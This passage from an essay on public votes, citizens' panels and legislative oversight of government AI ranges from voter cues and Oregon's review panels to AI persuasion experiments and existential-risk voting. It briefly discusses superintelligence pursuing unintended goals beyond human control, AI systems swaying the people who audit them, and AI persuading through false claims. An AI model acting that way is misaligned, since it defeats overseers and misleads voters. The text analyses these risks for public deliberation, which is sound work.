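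A voter who follows a speaker's advice can misjudge whether he shares her interests. Suppose he always knows which of two options is better for her, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that he shares her interests. If she is right, following his advice gives her the better option 70% of the time. If the true chance is 30%, she gets the better option only 30% of the time and would do better to toss a coin. In 1988, California's insurers exploited this kind of mistake by giving money to organisations that appeared to represent consumers.

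In Lupia's model, even when a voter knows little about a speaker, the speaker's advice can be more trustworthy if he may face a penalty for lying, if somebody may check what he says, or if he has to visibly give something up to say it. Lupia and McCubbins tested this in a laboratory, where people earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly after an adviser told them "heads" or "tails". Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the answer and whether he gained when they predicted correctly. The researchers expected people to follow the advice and choose well when the penalty for lying or the chance of a check was high enough, and Lupia reports that people could choose competently in a range of such experiments.

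A government could apply this to a vote on a fraud system by fining a vendor for false claims about its error rates and publishing who pays for each campaign. But cues are likely to be less clear than they were for car insurance, where insurers and drivers had plainly opposed interests. A caseworkers' union that opposes a fraud model may be protecting claimants, its members' jobs, or both. On California's Proposition 25, bail companies and civil rights groups campaigned on the same side, so a voter who wanted fairer bail could draw opposite conclusions depending on which of them she had heard about.

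Legislators use shortcuts too. As Lupia points out, they face hundreds or thousands of bills and leave most of the fact-finding to committees, which depend on civil servants and experts. Legislators have an advantage over voters because they can question their sources and have to keep dealing with them.

### Knowing more without voting better

Good cues may also make less difference than the insurance study suggests. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, examines California's Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Supporters spent almost $10 million, and opponents, funded by the electricity companies, spent almost $30 million.

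In November 2008, student volunteers interviewed 1,002 people leaving 13 polling places in San Diego. They first asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised prices, which gave a measure of each voter's preference that Lupia's survey had lacked. Several minutes later, they asked how people had voted on Proposition 7 and tested whether they knew two facts about it and the companies' position.

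About 26% of survey respondents had voted against their own stated preference. Neither knowing the facts nor knowing the companies' position made a measurable difference. But only 2.4% of respondents got all three answers right, and more than a third got none. With so few well-informed people to compare, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Some of the apparent mistakes may have been sensible votes. Several large environmental groups also opposed Proposition 7 because they thought it was badly drafted. A voter who wanted more renewable energy and took their advice would have had a good reason to vote no, but the survey would have counted her as confused. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that some supporters of renewable energy may have had other reasons to vote no.

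### Voting no, or not voting

The errors in San Diego were mostly mistaken no votes. Among people who favoured renewable energy, 35.7% voted no, whereas 12.5% of those who opposed it voted yes. This fits a theory by Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan that voters who find a measure complicated vote no to be safe. *Who Changes Their Minds?* describes a similar conventional wisdom, apparently shared by campaign professionals, that support for ballot propositions always falls during the campaign, so a measure that starts below 50% is bound to lose.

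However, voting no doesn't always protect a cautious voter. People who voted no on Proposition 25 because they distrusted algorithms left in place the ones counties were already using.

Other voters leave the question blank. About 12% of the San Diego voters who came to the polls did not vote on Proposition 7. Abstaining can be a reasonable way to leave a question to people who know more, but it improves the result only if those who abstain know less than those who vote.

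### The words on the ballot

The ballot is the only source of information that every voter sees, so campaigners fight over its wording. In some states they file several versions of an initiative to get different official titles, test the titles in polls and focus groups, and go ahead with the version whose title is most popular. In 2009 a California judge ordered that the title of a budget measure say it "changes" the budget process rather than "reforms" it.

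The wording of a ballot measure can be accurate and still favour one side. In 2008, California's attorney general gave Proposition 8 a title saying that it "eliminates" the right of same-sex couples to marry. Its supporters wanted a title saying that only marriage between a man and a woman was valid. Both versions described what the measure would do. A measure on benefits software could likewise be described as protecting public money from fraud or as letting software stop payments.

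Nobody knows how many votes such choices change. Burnett and colleagues found little research on the question, but they cite a 1979 study by Roger Gafke and David Leuthold in which confusing titles did the most harm to people who knew little beforehand. Burnett and colleagues suggest making ballot summaries more like food nutrition labels, with about 250 words on a measure's practical effects. They point to Oregon, whose ballots already describe the results of a yes vote and a no vote in up to 25 words each.

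A label for a fraud system could give the main facts in that space, including how many innocent people the system would flag for each extra fraud it caught and what would happen to their payments in the meantime. Somebody would have to choose the figures, and Burnett and colleagues accept that officials' own views influence what they write even when they try to be neutral.

### Switzerland's two votes on electronic identity

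Switzerland has voted twice on an electronic identity, or e-ID, which lets people prove online who they are. A law that parliament passed in 2019 would have let private companies issue it. Critics objected that the state was giving away one of its basic tasks, and about 64% of voters rejected the law in March 2021.

The government then drafted a new law. Only the state would issue the e-ID, which would be free and voluntary, and the data would stay with the user. Every large party except the Swiss People's Party supported it, but smaller groups collected 55,344 valid signatures to force another referendum. On 28 September 2025 the law passed with 50.4% of the vote, a margin of roughly 20,000 votes.

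The first rejection led to a real change. Voters could object to companies issuing official identities without understanding encryption, and the campaign showed the government what it had to fix. By 2025 that objection no longer mattered much. In gfs.bern's post-vote survey for the Federal Chancellery, even 67% of no voters agreed that a state system was better than depending on technology companies. Opponents now worried more about whether the state's own system was safe, which is harder for voters to judge.

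In the same survey of 3,319 eligible voters, 81% of those who voted on the e-ID said the proposal was fairly easy to understand, compared with 61% for a property tax measure on the same ballot. Most (64%) had known from the start how they would vote, and only 8% decided at the last moment. The official booklet was the most widely used source of information, at 87%, but for many people it can only have confirmed a decision they had already made.

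### Feeling informed

Voters can find a proposal easy without understanding the system behind it. A voter can know that a yes vote means a free, optional, state-issued e-ID without knowing where her data goes or how somebody might steal it. Psychologists call a related mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a zip or a toilet works until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

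The survey did not test technical knowledge, but some answers suggest that people were more confident than they had reason to be. When asked whether the e-ID was insecure and protected privacy poorly, 45% agreed, 44% disagreed and only 11% did not know. Among yes voters, 14% agreed, compared with 78% of no voters. If people had studied the design independently, their answers would probably not have matched their votes so closely. About a quarter of voters on each side gave no reason when asked to explain their vote in their own words.

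Even basic facts about the e-ID were in dispute. In *The referendum is not a rejection of digitalization* (2025), the Internet Society's Swiss chapter called it "a centralized digital credential" and complained that outsiders could not inspect all of its software. gfs.bern describes the data storage as decentralised. Both descriptions may be partly right, since one authority can issue a document that each user keeps on her own phone. But a voter who read both would have had to decide whom to believe.

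### Trust in the watchdog

Voters seem to have done that. The table shows the share who voted yes, by their trust in two institutions on a scale from 0 to 10: the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, who supervises the protection of personal data, and the Federal Council, the national government.

| Level of trust | Yes vote, by trust in the commissioner | Yes vote, by trust in the Federal Council |
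|---|---|---|
| Low (0–4) | 16% | 33% |
| Medium (5) | 43% | 36% |
| High (6–7) | 61% | 58% |
| Very high (8–10) | 79% | 64% |

Trust in the commissioner predicted the vote better than party did. On a measure of association from 0 to 1, trust in the commissioner scored 0.49, compared with 0.39 for party and 0.26 for trust in the Federal Council. General attitudes to digital technology scored slightly higher, at 0.54. Of the people who thought digital technology simplified life, 85% voted yes, compared with 15% of those who thought it caused social problems.

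These figures do not prove that trust caused the votes. The survey took place after the vote, so some opponents may have lost faith in the commissioner during the campaign, and a general suspicion of authority could explain both their distrust and their opposition. Following a watchdog's cue would still be sensible. In Lupia's terms, the voter needs to judge correctly that the commissioner knows the subject and is on her side, and both are easier to judge than the security of an e-ID.

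Voters' trust in an auditor should depend on her record. If she tells them that a fraud model will flag about 2,000 innocent people a year, and the number turns out to be 5,000, they should hear about it before they next rely on her advice. Otherwise they can only judge that advice by her reputation or by how they feel about the state.

### Who turns up

The Swiss survey also gives some idea of who does not vote on these decisions. Turnout that day was 49.6% overall, 60% among university graduates and 39% among people whose education had ended with compulsory schooling. In households with incomes below 3,000 francs, 32% voted, compared with 61% in those above 11,000 francs. Tenants also voted much less than homeowners, although the property tax measure on the same ballot probably widened that gap.

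Among people who stayed at home, 34% said they had forgotten to vote, 13% couldn't decide and only 11% found the subjects too complicated. Someone like Ana, a tenant who has lost her job, belongs to several of the groups that voted least. A referendum on housing allowances with the same turnout pattern would give less weight to the people whose payments the software could stop.

### A ballot of 130 pages

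Swiss voters had only two national questions to answer that day, whereas Colorado's official guide to its November 2026 ballot covered 14 statewide measures, and many voters had local ones as well. According to CBS Colorado's *AI prompt aims to help voters understand Colorado's lengthy 2026 ballot* (2026), the guide was about 130 pages long, the longest in more than 70 years. At two minutes a page, reading it would take more than four hours. A lobbyist published instructions for getting a chatbot to explain the measures in plain English, but voters who follow them have to trust the chatbot's explanations.

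A measure on government software would have to compete with all of this for voters' attention. Most voters would probably spend a few minutes on it and rely on an endorsement, the official title or their general view of technology. If Colorado put 14 AI systems and nothing else on every ballot, voting on 445 systems would take 32 elections, and by then agencies would have replaced nearly all the systems voters had approved.

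## Citizens' panels and AI advisers

Voters who can't study hundreds of AI systems could still use the conclusions of people who have studied a particular system. A citizens' panel can spend a week on a single ballot measure and then tell other voters what it learned. Oregon began using such panels in real elections in 2010, and researchers have followed the results closely.

### Five days on one measure

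Organisers of Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review draw a random sample of registered voters and choose about 24 who together resemble the electorate in age, sex, ethnicity, education, home area, party and voting history. In *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues describe how two panels worked in 2012. Members spent Monday learning about the process and the measure. On Tuesday they heard from supporters and opponents, and on Wednesday they questioned witnesses they had picked from a list. On Thursday the campaigners returned and the panel began writing its statement. On Friday the members finished the statement and held a press conference.

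The panel's one-page statement gives findings that most members consider accurate and relevant, then the arguments for and against the measure and how many members took each side. Oregon prints it in the Voters' Pamphlet, an official booklet that the state mails before the election to voters, who then decide on the measure.

A panel studying the fraud system that flagged Ana could ask the agency's statistician how she estimated missed fraud, and then ask a welfare lawyer to criticise her answer. But if 3% of voters receive a housing allowance, a random panel of 24 people has a 48% chance of including none of them, so the organisers would have to reserve places for claimants or call them as witnesses.

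The organisers also have some influence over what the panel hears. In Oregon, a non-profit group selected the campaigners and worked with them on the list of witnesses. Members didn't seem to feel steered, and on an average day fewer than one of the 24 said they had lacked a chance to speak. But these were their own impressions, and they couldn't easily know which witnesses were missing from the list.

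### What the statements did to voters

In 2010 a panel studied Measure 73, which set a 25-year minimum sentence for some repeat sex offenders and required jail for repeat drunk drivers. About 70% of voters supported it that September. The panel heard about possible side effects that the measure's supporters had not fully considered, and voted 21 to 3 against it.

In an online experiment, reading the panel's statement doubled the number of voters who at least leaned against Measure 73, according to *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making* (Gastil, 2017). The measure still passed with 56.9% of the vote.

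A second panel narrowly favoured Measure 74, which would have set up a supply system for medical marijuana. But Gastil and Knobloch, in their *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, found that people who read the panel's statement became less willing to support the measure, so readers were evidently not just copying the panel's majority. They may have taken the listed drawbacks seriously, or voted no to be safe once they saw how complicated the measure was.

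The evidence on knowledge is stronger. In 2012, Knobloch and colleagues gave each of 400 Oregon voters either the panel's statement on a corporate tax measure, one of two other sets of official or campaign material, or nothing, then asked ten factual questions. Those who read the statement answered about twice as many correctly as those who read nothing. Gastil (2023) pooled experiments on 13 such reviews, with 10,872 voters, and again found that reading the panel's statement improved knowledge. There was little sign that people accepted only the facts that suited their side.

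Gastil proposed panels of this kind in 2000, so he has an interest in their success. More tests by people without that interest would be useful. He does not claim that readers made better choices, because nobody has the authority to say which choice was right. That seems correct for a value choice such as how long to jail people.

### How many voters saw them

The experiments showed people the statement, but voters in a real election have to find it in the pamphlet. *The Citizens’ Initiative Review*, a slide presentation about the programme, reports that 29% of voters had read at least one statement in 2010, 43% in 2012 and 44% in 2014. The first figure comes from only 68 people and could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. For 2012, Knobloch and colleagues report that 53% of voters had read one of the two statements and 44% the other, which doesn't fit with 43% having read at least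 one.

All these figures are probably too high. Fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers tried to survey took part, and people who agree to answer questions about an election are more likely than others to have read the pamphlet. A fair guess is that well under half of Oregon's voters saw a statement.

The panels are also easy to stop. The Oregon Legislature's 2013 briefing *Citizens Initiative Review Commission* describes a commission that had no permanent staff and relied on donations rather than the state's general budget. Under *Oregon Revised Statutes Elections § 250.149* (FindLaw, 2023), the commission may not hold panels in a year when its account runs short. A legislature that disliked the panels could therefore let them lapse without voting to abolish them.

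### Ireland's panels, in victory and defeat

Ireland uses panels earlier, to help decide what the question should be. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. Most members (64%) favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, which went further than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then studied the panel's report, and the government published an outline of the law it would introduce if the ban was removed. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban, on a turnout of 64%.

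Another panel of the same size examined gender equality in 2020 and 2021. It recommended amending the constitution to protect families not based on marriage, and to replace a passage about women's duties in the home with a duty on the state to support care in the home and the wider community. The government put both subjects to a vote in March 2024. Nearly every large party supported the amendments, but 67.7% of voters rejected the one on family and 73.9% rejected the one on care. Turnout was 44%.

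The government's changes to the panel's wording, a common explanation for the two defeats, can't explain both. The care amendment covered only care by family members and said the state would "strive" to support it, which disability campaigners thought was too weak. But the family amendment was closer to what the panel had asked for, and its problem was the phrase "durable relationships", which ministers struggled to define. In 2018, voters could read the outline of the planned law before they decided.

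The subject probably mattered more than the procedure. Irish people had argued about abortion for 35 years, and many had made up their minds long before the panel met. An earlier panel, which also included politicians, had backed both same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidents. On the same day in 2015, 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage and 73% rejected the lower age. A panel's support evidently doesn't persuade voters, though it may give nervous politicians a reason to hold a referendum.

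### Two juries on AI decisions

Panels on AI in public services have been rarer and less powerful. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, worked with researchers to hold two citizens' juries on whether decisions made by AI should have to come with an explanation. Each jury met for five days and had 18 members, selected to resemble the population.

The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which suspects to offer rehabilitation instead of a charge. For each, they had to weigh accuracy against explanation. For the two medical uses, they mostly preferred the more accurate system even if nobody could explain its results. For jobs and criminal justice, they gave explanation at least as much weight, partly because people who know why they were turned down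 can do something about it.

The juries influenced the regulator's 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to consider the setting, the urgency and the effect on the person, much as the jurors had. They had less influence on the law. The guidance isn't binding, and in 2025 Parliament loosened the legal limits on fully automated decisions.

### How much power a panel gets

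Governments often say a panel gives people a say without specifying what happens if the government dislikes the panel's answer. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents the Democracy Levels framework, a scale of how much power over a decision passes from an authority that could act alone to a democratic process. The table applies the framework to a hypothetical panel on how many innocent people a fraud system may flag for each extra fraud caught.

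| Level | What the democratic process does | The limit on wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The agency sets the limit |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The panel suggests a limit, and the agency does what it likes with the suggestion |
| L2 | Writes a decision that applies by default | The panel's limit takes effect unless the minister changes or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
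| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The limit takes effect and the minister can't veto it |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met | Every major update to the model triggers a new binding panel |
| L5 | Also governs how and when such processes happen | Democratic bodies decide which updates trigger a panel and how it works |

The British juries were at L1. France's climate convention of 2019 sounded much stronger, but in practice it was also at L1. Ter-Minassian recounts that the president promised to submit its proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct implementation. The 150 members made 149 proposals, most of which did not take effect in their original form.

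Ireland combines two levels. The government chooses when to call a panel and may rewrite its advice (L1), but the constitution requires a binding referendum on every amendment. Oregon's panels are harder to classify because they only advise other voters, while the initiative itself takes power from the state.

A higher level is not always better, because a badly informed panel does more damage with a binding vote than with an advisory one. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether members are representative and informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can bind itself. Even at L3, the authority can refuse a decision that turns out to be infeasible, so whoever judges feasibility could take back much of the panel's power, for example by declaring that no available model can meet the panel's limit.

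The framework also fits companies better than governments. A company that sets its own rules for a chatbot is at L0, but an elected council that sets a fraud limit without a panel still has to answer to voters. Moving that decision to a panel of 24 might make it better informed, but wouldn't obviously make it more democratic.

### Asking a chatbot about the ballot

A citizens' panel can study only a few ballot measures a year, while a chatbot can explain all of them to anyone at any time. The instructions for Colorado's 2026 ballot suggest that some voters already use chatbots this way, but good evidence on how well this works is hard to find.

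The closest test, *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), concerned elections rather than ballot measures. Participants used a chatbot version of a voting advice application, a tool that compares a voter's opinions with those of parties. Most agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. Participants without a degree had nearly twice the odds of reporting a larger gain as those with a master's degree or higher. The ratings measure only how informed people felt, so they don't show whether the gains were real.

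*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a more encouraging study, in which Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. Internet search is a sensible comparison, because a voter without a chatbot would probably search the web. For a referendum, it would be better to compare the chatbot with the panel's one-page statement and quiz voters on the measure a week later.

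A chatbot that gets every fact right can still be biased in what it leaves out. Asked about a fraud-detection system, it might mention the money saved but omit the people left waiting for rent money. An election office could reduce this risk by offering a chatbot that answers only from the text of the measure, the official cost estimate and the citizens' panel's statement. It could also publish a sample of the chatbot's answers so that both campaigns can check for remaining errors.

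### AI in the panel room

AI can also help run a panel by translating, summarising long discussions and looking for positions that most members could accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Members of a small group write down their views, and the AI drafts statements that might satisfy all of them. The members then rank the drafts and criticise the winner, and the AI revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead. The system did not check whether the participants' claims were true.

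A statement that everyone likes may leave out a point that mattered to two people out of 24. Reber (2025) observes in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that experts know how to judge a translation but are much less sure how to judge a summary of a political debate. Oregon's format partly avoids this problem because the minority writes its own section.

*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) describes four workshops held in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024. The workshops used an AI platform with deliberate interruptions to slow participants down and encourage them to question its output. The paper concludes that such tools should be flexible and open to challenge. This is plausible, but four workshops can't show that the interruptions improved anyone's decisions.

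Political choices can also be built into the software that selects a panel's members. Ohren and colleagues relay a case in which the selection algorithm for a global citizens' assembly left out participants from Pacific island states, which are among the places most exposed to climate change. It apparently did so on grounds of fairness. A proportional sample gives a small population few places, and somebody has to decide whether a badly affected population should get more.

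### Searching an agency's records

Legislators might gain more from AI than voters, because they have more to read and have staff who can check the results. A full-time reader who spent one minute on each of the 958,000 documents that the Robodebt inquiry received would need almost nine years to get through them.

A language model could search such a collection by meaning. Committee staff might ask for every document in which someone doubts that income averaging is legal, including emails that never use the word "illegal", and then sort the results by date to see who knew what and when. They would still have to open each original, since a model can misread or invent passages.

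It is harder to know what the search missed. Suppose the AI selects 2,000 documents, and staff read a random 1,000 of the roughly 950,000 others and find one that it should have included. Their best estimate is that it missed about 950, but the true number could be between a few dozen and several thousand. A search that is accurate on average can also miss the one document that matters most. The Dutch childcare affair largely depended on a single memo, and no search would have found it while the cabinet withheld it. AI therefore can't replace the legal power to demand documents, though it makes that power more valuable.

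### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If the agency and the committee use the same model, or two models with similar training, the committee's model may repeat the agency's errors. For example, an agency's model summarises 10,000 appeal files and makes a serious mistake in 500. The committee's checker normally catches 80% of such mistakes. If its failures are unrelated to those of the agency's model, it finds 400 and misses 100.

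If half of the 500 mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, such as confusing gross pay with net pay, the checker misses all 250 of those. It still catches 80% of the others, so it finds 200 mistakes in total and misses 300. The committee, still relying on the 80% figure, would take those 200 to be 80% of all mistakes and assume that only 50 had slipped through, which would make the agency look more accurate than it is.

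Buying the checker from another company helps only if its model fails in different ways. It is safer to use a different kind of evidence, such as having staff read a random sample of files or phone claimants and ask to see their payslips. A few such calls would have shown that Robodebt's income averages were unreliable.

An overseer who questions an AI system directly faces a further risk, because the system may be better at convincing her than she is at spotting its errors. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with their own goals could sway the people who audit them. They did not test this, but their experiments show how persuasive AI has become.

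### Champion debaters against AI

The study first appeared in June 2026, and its revised version covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a partner trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

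The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their conversations.

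The table gives the average shift towards the proposal, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

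Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the persuader group.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When restricted to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

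Claims did not have to be true to persuade participants. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Voters who rely on cues are safer when a speaker fears being caught lying, but these participants were very unlikely to catch a lie.

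In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on a new donation. This decline is only partly reassuring for a referendum, because a campaign can concentrate its conversations in the last week before the vote.

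A larger obstacle is getting people to talk at all. These participants earned about £12 an hour, while an unpaid voter at home can close the window. The participants were also talking to strangers, and might have trusted a friend or a union representative more than any AI.

Still, a campaign using AI does not need staff to talk to voters. Switzerland's e-ID law passed by about 20,000 votes, so it would have failed if slightly more than 10,000 supporters had switched sides. If one conversation in 20 changed a vote, opponents would have needed to talk to about 200,000 supporters. At 14 minutes each, those conversations would take human canvassers about 47,000 hours. A campaign using AI could hold them all in an evening, if it could find those voters.

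Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that build these systems could decide which positions their models argue for. Those companies would have a direct interest in the result of a vote on whether government should buy more AI.

### A fictional referendum in 2029

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, the political scientist David Altman (2026) describes an explicitly fictional scenario set in a large European country in 2029. Untraceable backers use AI to draft an initiative for mass deportations and to direct the volunteers who collect signatures. Invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers then argue for it in thousands of online forums, and a fake recording makes a political leader appear to endorse it. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and violent protests follow.

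Altman predicts more generally that AI will make initiatives cheaper and more frequent, because it removes the need for lawyers and experienced organisers. This had not happened in Oregon by 2026. According to News From The States (2026), none of the 88 initiatives filed there reached the November ballot, leaving voters with no initiatives for the first time since 1966. One state in one year is weak evidence, but initiatives still need signatures from real people.

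The scenario's persuasion is more plausible, though perhaps for a different reason. Altman expects AI to win by telling each voter a story that suits their fears. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts and apparent facts. Those experiments tested conversations rather than crowds of fake people, and nobody has measured what happens when a voter sees hundreds of invented neighbours agreeing with each other.

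Altman wants the law to require labels on AI-generated political content and to punish those who pay for fake grassroots campaigns. Labels would show voters where a message came from, but he accepts that some models can already remove the digital marks that labels rely on, and research so far has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Penalties would work only if investigators could identify and reach the people paying, which they could not do in his hypothetical case.

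His other main proposal is a compulsory gap between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote, with organised public debate in between. This looks more useful because it doesn't depend on detecting AI. Oregon's panels already meet in such a gap, in August for a November vote. Their members question the campaigners face to face, where neither side can present large numbers of invented witnesses, and the state sends voters the panel's statement on paper.

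## Public consent to irreversible risks

An agency that regrets using a fraud-detection system can switch it off, repay people like Ana and submit to an inquiry. Some choices about AI might leave nobody able to take any of these steps. An existential choice is a decision that could end humanity or permanently remove its ability to govern itself. The term covers two quite different decisions.

One decision that carries an irreversible risk is whether to build a system that might kill everyone. The main candidate for such a system is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. It might pursue goals its makers never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Because somebody has to decide to build it, a country could in principle hold a vote first.

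The other question is whether to hand over governing authority that people can't take back. Everyone might survive this and live comfortably. But the handover could happen through thousands of small purchases and delegations, each sensible, so there may never be an obvious time to hold a vote.

### How safe is safe enough?

Suppose a superintelligence would bring a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it isn't, both compared with never building it. If the probability that it is safe is *p*, the expected gain from building it is *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. The rule is to proceed only if this gain is positive, which requires *p* to be greater than *L*/(*L* + *B*).

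| Size of the loss compared with the benefit | Minimum probability of safety | Greatest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 times | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 times | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 9,999 times | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

Someone who thinks the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit should refuse unless the system is more than 99% likely to be safe.

Even if a system passes this test, waiting may be better than building it now. With the same 99-to-1 weighting, a system that is 99.5% likely to be safe has an expected gain of half of *B*. If ten more years of research would raise the probability to 99.9%, the expected gain rises to 0.9 of *B*. Waiting is then better unless the delay destroys more than about 40% of the benefit. During the delay, however, some people will die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured.

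The rule also assumes that if one developer refuses, nobody builds the system. Suppose a company thinks its own system is 95% likely to be safe and a rival's only 90%, both well below the 99% threshold. If the company is sure that the rival will go ahead, it can still argue that everyone is better off if it builds first. The rival may believe the same about itself. An agreement that stopped both would be better than either outcome, but a vote in one country can't produce it.

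People disagree a great deal about the size of the loss, *L*. Human extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent future generations from existing. Some philosophers think this second loss is so large that building superintelligence would be acceptable only if it were almost certain to be safe. But a safe superintelligence might also benefit those future generations or prevent some other catastrophe, so the benefit, *B*, could be enormous too.

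### What a vote can settle

Weighing *L* against *B* is a value choice that voters are entitled to make. A person with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a greater risk than a healthy parent of three. The probability that a system is safe, however, is a technical judgement, and approval by 70% of voters would not reduce a one-in-ten chance that the system kills everyone.

A good ballot question might ask voters for the highest chance of disaster they would accept. Suppose that of 100 voters, 20 would accept up to 1 in 10, 40 would accept up to 1 in 100, and 40 would accept no more than 1 in 1,000. If the best estimate of the risk is 1 in 200, 60 voters would approve the system. That is enough for a simple majority but not for a two-thirds majority. A supermajority rule therefore works much like a stricter safety standard, because the deciding vote belongs to a more cautious voter.

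Asking for one number also avoids the circular majorities that can arise when people rank three packages. But small probabilities are hard to picture, and 1 in 1,000 may feel much like 1 in 10,000. It might help to explain that a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone means about eight million expected deaths. This is accurate, but it would probably make voters more cautious than the fraction alone, so whoever writes the question has some influence over the result.

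Estimating the risk is also hard. If some experts put the probability that the system is safe at 99.9% and others at 80%, a voter who requires more than 99% can approve it only if she gives the second group less than about 5% of the weight, so a fairly small group of credible pessimists is enough to prevent her approval.

### A finished reactor that never started

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start the nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The government supported starting the plant, which was finished but possibly dangerous.

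In *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer reports that when the project began in the early 1970s, more than half of the people in the region supported the plant and over 30% didn't care. Protests then spread, and a government information campaign in 1976 mostly gave opponents places to meet. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had resisted a referendum, but he called one when he couldn't win the opposition's votes in parliament.

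Voters rejected the plant by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* gives the turnout as 64.1%, so about a third of eligible voters were enough to stop it.

It is hard to say how far voters were judging the reactor itself. According to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, by Austria's national history museum (hdgö), the main opposition party turned against nuclear power overnight. Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE argues that this hint did not decide the vote, citing a mid-1980 survey of 1,500 people in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. The survey partly supports this, but by then the Three Mile Island accident in the United States had given people a new reason to oppose nuclear power.

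Parliament banned nuclear power that December. A year later it resolved unanimously that any change to the ban would need a two-thirds parliamentary majority and another referendum. This was an early form of ratification, a rule that a decision takes effect only after voters or their representatives approve it.

The members of parliament Heindl, Köck and Resch (1985) tried to use that route in *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie*, which proposed a referendum in which both answers would have legal force. A yes vote would automatically repeal the ban, while a no vote would write it into the constitution and require the owners to dispose of the plant as economically as possible. They pointed out that an ordinary referendum on repealing the ban would leave the plant's future unsettled if voters said no, a flaw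 that California's Proposition 25 had.

Their case on safety was fairly strong on paper. A parliamentary subcommittee had considered seven of eight safety problems solved, and the Soviet Union had just offered to take the spent fuel, which was the eighth problem. The country's reactor safety commission called the plant safe by strict international standards. Just under 14 months later, a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The disaster ended the argument, although it did not prove the Austrian experts wrong, because the Soviet reactor had a very different design. Bayer concludes that political parties did more than the protest movement or the public to create the consensus against nuclear power that followed. The Austrian National Council's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich*, a constitutional law, now forbids anyone to build a nuclear power station or start an existing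 one.

Austria's 1978 vote against starting up its nuclear plant was expensive, since the unused plant eventually cost about 14 billion schillings (roughly €1 billion). But the decision could still be reversed, and politicians tried for seven years to reverse it. A vote in favour would have been harder to undo, because running a reactor makes it radioactive.

A nuclear reactor is harmless without fuel, so the public can vote on it after it is built, but an AI system can act while its developers are still training and testing it. A vote on superintelligence would therefore have to come before the most dangerous training, when nobody could yet inspect the finished system.

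### Swiss voters turn down a say

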